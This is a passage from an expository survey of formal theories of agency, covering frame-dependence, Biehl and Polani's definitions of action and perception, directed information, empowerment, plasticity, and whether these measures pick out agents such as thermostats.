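These are good arguments about what one can learn from behaviour, but they are weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues, who look for norms inside the system. A bacterium whose metabolism stops will disintegrate whatever reward function an observer assigns to it, while a rock that stops rolling is still a rock. The need for a standard also doesn't make every standard arbitrary. Whether a robot adapts may depend on what one means by adapting, but once that is clear, the answer depends on the robot. The arguments still support the more modest point that a claim about agency is incomplete until someone names the boundary, variables and standards behind it. Abel and colleagues leave open how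 to choose among frames.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That consequence doesn't refute the view. But they also propose a test that is meant to need no frame. It sorts systems into three classes: those that react without memory, those that have memory but process it by fixed rules, and those whose own activity changes the rules. Only systems in the third class can be agents, though being in that class isn't enough to make a system an agent.

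The test can classify the same device differently depending on how it is described, which is the difficulty it was meant to avoid. Take a thermostat that learns from experience when to switch on. If the switching temperature is part of its rule, the thermostat's activity changes the rule, so it belongs to the third class. But if the temperature is part of its memory, the thermostat belongs to the second class, because the rule for updating that memory never changes. The paper's own examples are also inconsistent. It lists "classical on/off thermostats" among the systems without memory, but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, among those with memory.

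Other recent work stays closer to Barandiaran and colleagues. Amahury J. (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, describes agency as a system's anticipatory adjustment of its interaction with its surroundings. In this account, self-maintenance happens over time, as the system's parts act, decay and regenerate at different speeds, and each attribution of agency is tied to an explicit scale. This partly agrees with Abel and colleagues, since the scale has to be specified before agency can be attributed, but whether a system is an agent at that scale can still be tested. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the regress argument against boundaries that an outsider draws. It then focuses on how a system can initiate its own actions, which it explains using laws that apply to the agent at a coarse level of description, and does not formalize how a system could determine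 its own boundary.

### Action in a world that runs by itself

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, so the cells that make it up change over time. The rule determines everything that happens, so a glider seems unable to act. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) define action and perception for such patterns without assuming free choice, and their definitions also cover systems with random changes.

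An entity, in their sense, is a pattern that specifies the values of certain cells at certain times. Since that already includes everything the entity ever does, they look for its alternatives in other possible histories of the same system. An entity acts between one moment and the next if there is another entity, in another possible history, such that:

- both occupy the same cells at the earlier moment;
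- everything around them is identical at that moment;
- they differ at the next moment.

Suppose a robot decided last night whether to take an umbrella today. Two possible versions of this robot face the same sky and forecast, but one takes the umbrella and the other leaves it. Both act, because no one could have predicted their choices from their surroundings. A robot that obeys the forecast on its screen does not act, because its surroundings already determine what it will do next. Entities can also differ in which cells they occupy at the next moment, so growing or moving can count as an action.

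To define perception, Biehl and Polani hold the entity's past fixed and vary its surroundings. They group all surroundings that give the same probabilities to the entity's possible next states, and each group is one perception. If "sunny" and "cloudy" have the same effect on the umbrella robot, they are one perception to it, even though the screen shows different words. The definition requires that no single history contains two entities that share a past and differ only later.

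An ordinary agent whose memory M interacts with an environment E is a special case. There the new definition of perception reduces to the usual one, and the agent can act at time t exactly when

H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) > 0,

that is, when knowing the state of the environment leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state.

Control in a Cartesian frame also requires different results within one column, where the environment is fixed. Garrabrant assumes the rows, which are the agent's options, whereas Biehl and Polani find the alternatives in the system's own dynamics, even if those dynamics are deterministic.

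Unpredictability doesn't reliably indicate agency, though. By this definition, a robot acts when it tosses an internal coin to decide whether to take its umbrella, but an atom also acts when it decays at random. Biehl and Polani accept that random events shouldn't count as actions of agents, and expect that choosing suitable entities, or requiring actions to serve a goal, will exclude them. They also see a possible counterexample, because a random number generator can be useful to an agent.

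Their theory leaves the modeller to choose which patterns count as entities. The modeller might require that a pattern's parts sustain one another, much as Barandiaran and colleagues do, or that they be strongly integrated. The definitions also allow every pattern to count as an entity, including an arbitrary scattering of unrelated cells.

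## How can control and responsiveness be measured?

In a Cartesian frame, an agent either controls a property or doesn't, but measures from information theory come in degrees. Empowerment is the amount of information that can flow from an agent's actions to its later observations, and plasticity is the amount that can flow from its observations to its later actions.

### Information and its direction

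Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has none. In the umbrella example, rain has a probability of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.88 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y, and the mutual information is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The neighbour still has an average of 0.69 bits of uncertainty about rain after seeing whether the robot is carrying its umbrella, so this observation provides 0.19 bits of information about rain.

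The weather also carries 0.19 bits about the umbrella, because mutual information is symmetric. It therefore can't show which of the two influences the other. In 1990 James Massey defined directed information, which takes the order of events into account. Suppose that in each round i an agent emits an action Aᵢ and then receives an observation Oᵢ. Over n rounds, the two flows are

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to n

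I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n.

Each term measures how much one side's signals so far improve a prediction of the other side's next signal when the other side's earlier signals are already known. The second sum starts at round 2 because the first action comes before any observation.

If the umbrella robot sees the forecast, chooses, and then sees the weather, its choice doesn't improve a prediction of the weather made from the forecast, so no information flows from the umbrella to the weather. However, 0.81 bits flow from the forecast to the umbrella. This is the full entropy of the robot's choice, which it makes one way on 25% of days and the other way on 75%.

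Two coin games show the extremes. In one, the agent flips a fair coin in every round and the environment copies the result. In the other, the environment flips the coin, and the agent takes a fixed first action and then repeats the last result it saw.

| | Actions to observations | Observations to actions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment copies the agent's coins | n bits | 0 | n bits |
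| Agent copies the environment's coins | 0 | n − 1 bits | n − 1 bits |

In both games, the two flows add up to the mutual information between the complete sequences. This is always true, and is known as the conservation law:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A).

This is because the mutual information can be built up one signal at a time. Each new action adds the information that earlier observations gave about it, and each new observation adds the information that the actions so far gave about it. Grouping these amounts by direction, from observations to actions or from actions to observations, gives the two sums.

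The split depends on knowing who moves first in each round. The monograph *Directed Information* (2026) also gives a version of the split with a separate term for information exchanged within a round. In the first game, all n bits would go into that term, since someone who saw only matching pairs of signals couldn't tell which side was copying.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or robot, so that a designer wouldn't have to write a new one for each task. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, that money does the same for a person, and that players of the board game Othello improved their strategy when they began to count available moves. But two actions are different options only if they have different results. They therefore defined empowerment as

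max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for a sequence of n actions. It is the capacity of a communication channel that runs from the agent's actuators, through the world, to its sensors. Only effects that the agent can perceive count. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, for example, but this doesn't empower a patient who never perceives the result.

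In the first coin game, this definition gives 1 bit however long the game lasts, because the last observation reveals only the last coin. Klyubin and colleagues mention that one could count the whole sequence of observations instead. Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 version does this, and also lets the agent respond to what it observes. It is the maximum of I(A → O) over the agent's possible policies, which is n bits in this game. Mutual information is not a suitable measure of control once an agent can respond, because in the second game it would assign the agent n − 1 bits of control over coins that it only repeats.

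### Plasticity and the trade-off

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the maximum of I(O → A), the information flow from its observations to its actions, over a chosen set of environments. For a single environment, plasticity is that flow. They also extend Massey's formula so that the observations and actions can come from any two periods, such as early and late in training. An agent that ignores its observations has zero plasticity in every environment.

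Exchanging actions and observations turns an agent into an environment, so the agent's empowerment is the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, for instance, Alice's bets are Bob's observations, so her influence on his play is both her empowerment and his plasticity. Even the most capable agent therefore has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions.

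The conservation law limits how large the two can be together. Their sum is the mutual information between the sequences, which can't exceed the entropy of either one. With |𝒜| possible actions and |𝒪| possible observations, this means that over the same n rounds

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n log₂ min(|𝒜|, |𝒪|).

The bound above counts the length of an interval from round a to round b as b − a + 1. The printed theorem uses b − a, which would allow only n − 1 bits in the coin games, but the first game transmits n. If either an agent's empowerment or its plasticity reaches the limit over an interval, the other is zero. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent might alternate between periods of high empowerment and periods of high plasticity.

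An agent has to trade control against responsiveness only when its channel is full. Suppose each signal has two bits instead of one. The agent can use one bit for its own coin flip, which the environment copies, and the other to repeat the environment's last coin flip. Then n bits flow from actions to observations and n − 1 flow back, as much as in the two games combined. Garrabrant's theorem that no property is both controllable and observable has no such exception for spare capacity.

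The limit also applies only to information that flows between one agent and one environment. If an agent that copies each observation interacts with an environment that copies each action, both will repeat the agent's first action forever, and no information will flow either way. Yet the same agent would have high plasticity in an environment that flipped coins, and an agent that flipped coins would have high empowerment in the copying environment.

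Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n. Each room has a lever and a light, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. In room i, pulling the lever changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip determines the light. The lever therefore has no effect in room 0, where the light always gives the mouse new information, and always works in room n. If the coin's bias drifts over time, a mouse in room 0 can track the drift, but a mouse that keeps pulling the lever in room n learns nothing about it.

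However, room 0 only makes plasticity possible, because a mouse that ignores the light has none there. The description also suggests that an untouched light changes half the time in every room. If so, the mouse in room n can make the light change but can't stop it from changing, and its choice of whether to pull carries at most 0.32 bits per step instead of 1.

### An agent that seeks plasticity

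Researchers have written many algorithms that maximise empowerment. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, give one for plasticity. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Here s and a are the last state and action, s′ and a′ are the next ones, γ is the discount factor, and the agent observes the state directly:

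V(s, a) = max E[ log (π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′) ].

The maximum is over policies π, and q(a′ | s, a) is the probability of the next action before the agent has seen s′. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the new state and the agent's response to it, so the agent earns reward by doing different things in different states. It can't choose its response to each state separately, because how informative one response is depends on the others. With four actions and ten possible next states, there are about a million combinations of responses, and Lucas and Precup use dynamic programming to search them faster. They prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to a single solution, and that the agent never needs to randomise.

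The paper's smallest test has two states and two actions. In state 0, the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. In state 1, one action reliably leads to state 0 and the other keeps the agent where it is. The agent learned to leave state 1 at once, and ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Its empowerment was zero even though it used its control in state 1 every time to return to state 0. Its policy was deterministic, so anyone who knew the state could predict the action, and no information flowed from its actions.

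The figure of 0.92 also seems too high. If state 0 leads to either state with equal probability, the agent spends a third of its time in state 1, and 0.92 bits is the entropy of its action considered alone. Massey's formula also accounts for earlier actions, which make the next one easier to predict because state 1 always leads back to state 0. The flow is therefore only about 0.67 bits per step.

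Lucas and Precup also acknowledge that policies with the same value in their equation can differ in plasticity. The equation measures only the response to the newest state. An agent that copied each coin flip one step late would get a value of zero, although 1 bit of information per step would flow from its observations to its actions.

In a larger test, an agent in a grid of 35 cells could cross one of two bridges. One led to a room where its movements worked normally, and the other to a room where every action sent it to a random cell. It chose the random room, where it responded to everything it saw but its choice of action had no effect on where it went next. Curious agents can similarly get stuck in front of a noisy television, but they seek the unpredictable percepts themselves, while this agent needs them to have something to respond to.

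The agent that copies coins doesn't have to learn anything either. It has as much plasticity as its channel allows, but its policy never changes. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore recommends reporting plasticity together with a separate measure of learning, such as how much the agent's parameters change. Abel and colleagues mention the option of measuring how much observations influence the agent's policy or memory instead of its actions.

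### Influence without randomness

An agent in a deterministic environment always has zero plasticity. Its past actions already determine what it has observed, so the observations add nothing to a prediction of its next action. A robot that reads a sign in a fixed maze and turns left has zero plasticity, even if it would have turned right had the sign been different. Abel and colleagues accept this result, arguing that such an environment could not have gone any other way, so the agent has nothing to respond to.

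The mirror result implies that no information flows from a deterministic agent's actions to its observations. The umbrella robot's best policy is deterministic, so anyone who has seen the forecast learns nothing more from the robot's choice about whether it will come home wet. Its actual flow is therefore zero, even though the umbrella halves the risk of a soaking. If the robot chose by coin toss on days with a "rainy" forecast, about 0.1 bits would flow, but its average score on those days would fall from 56 points to 42. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes maximising directed information as the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate.

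Defining empowerment as a maximum avoids this problem, because the maximum is taken over all policies, including those that randomise. But the result describes the agent's body and surroundings rather than its behaviour. An introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), notes that even an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't choose its actions from the distribution that achieves the maximum. That distribution is used only to measure what the agent could do.

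### Influence without value

Klyubin and colleagues noted early on that influence need not be useful. An animal living in complete darkness would lose its eyes if it evolved for empowerment. But if it could produce a flash that it could see, it would keep both its eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash helped it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how this could mislead a robot that tries to help a person by maximising the person's empowerment. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can give them a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. They can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have 8³ distinguishable sequences and an empowerment of 9 bits. If the robot instead lets them reach their goal, they can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible outcomes and an empowerment of 3.70 bits. The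 robot would choose the switches, and the person would never reach their goal.

In less contrived settings, empowerment is a rough guide to how attainable goals are from a given state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on how attainable the goals were, and found an average rank correlation of 0.58. The two rankings were more likely to agree in these environments because there were no useless switches.

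A measure can take goals into account and still not show whether people attain them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study goal revelation, which is how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from what happens. In one of their examples, an interface gives people what they want 90% of the time, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires it so that each of two goals produces the other's outcome, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but nobody gets what they want. Only measures of whether people attain their goals distinguish the two interfaces.

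### Information and causes

Directed information takes the order of events into account, but order alone doesn't establish a cause. If damp air makes the umbrella robot's gripper close before it rains, the grip helps to predict the rain, and Massey's formula gives a positive flow from action to observation. Abel and colleagues' definition of an agent excludes this case because it lets an action depend only on the history and on chance. That condition may not hold when the flow is estimated from recordings of a real robot. Klyubin and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by assuming complete control over the actions, which makes the channel causal.

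The corresponding test for plasticity would be to change the environment from outside and see how the agent responds. Abel and colleagues suggest building the set of environments from such interventions, for example by shuffling the labels in a classification task, but they leave a full causal account to later work. Their present definition finds the largest flow within any one environment and doesn't compare behaviour across environments. Suppose the robot faces two fixed mazes, and the sign makes it turn left in one and right in the other. Its plasticity is zero in each maze, so it is zero relative to the pair. If a coin flip decides which maze it enters, the two mazes become a single random environment, and 1 bit flows from the sign to the turn. Whether the robot is plastic therefore depends on whether the modeller treats the choice of maze as fixed or random.

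### Are both quantities enough for agency?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They leave a full analysis to later work and don't settle whether the test concerns actual or potential flows.

Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off above it, in a room where people open the door at random. The temperature affects the switching, so the thermostat has positive plasticity. If the test uses actual flows, a perfectly reliable thermostat has zero empowerment and doesn't count as an agent. If its switch fails at random 1% of the time, it can have up to 0.08 bits of empowerment per step, and so it counts as an agent because of the fault. Two deterministic chess programs playing each other would both fail the test, because both have zero plasticity and zero empowerment.

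If the test uses potential flows, the reliable thermostat passes, because some way of operating the heater would send information to the temperature sensor. This result conflicts with many accounts of agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the thermostat partial credit for sensing the effect of its own switching, but classifies it as a system, not an agent, because it does little more than compare the temperature with a set value. *Discovering Agents* (2022) excludes an existing thermostat because it wouldn't adapt if someone changed what the heater does. It does count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change.

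The mirror result is a more serious problem for the test than counting thermostats as very simple agents, which one could accept. The thermostat's plasticity is the room's empowerment, and its empowerment is the room's plasticity, so the room passes the test whenever the thermostat does, whether the flows are actual or potential. The test can detect that two systems influence each other, but identifying the thermostat as the agent requires a further condition that treats the two systems differently, such as Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent regulate its interactions by its own norms.
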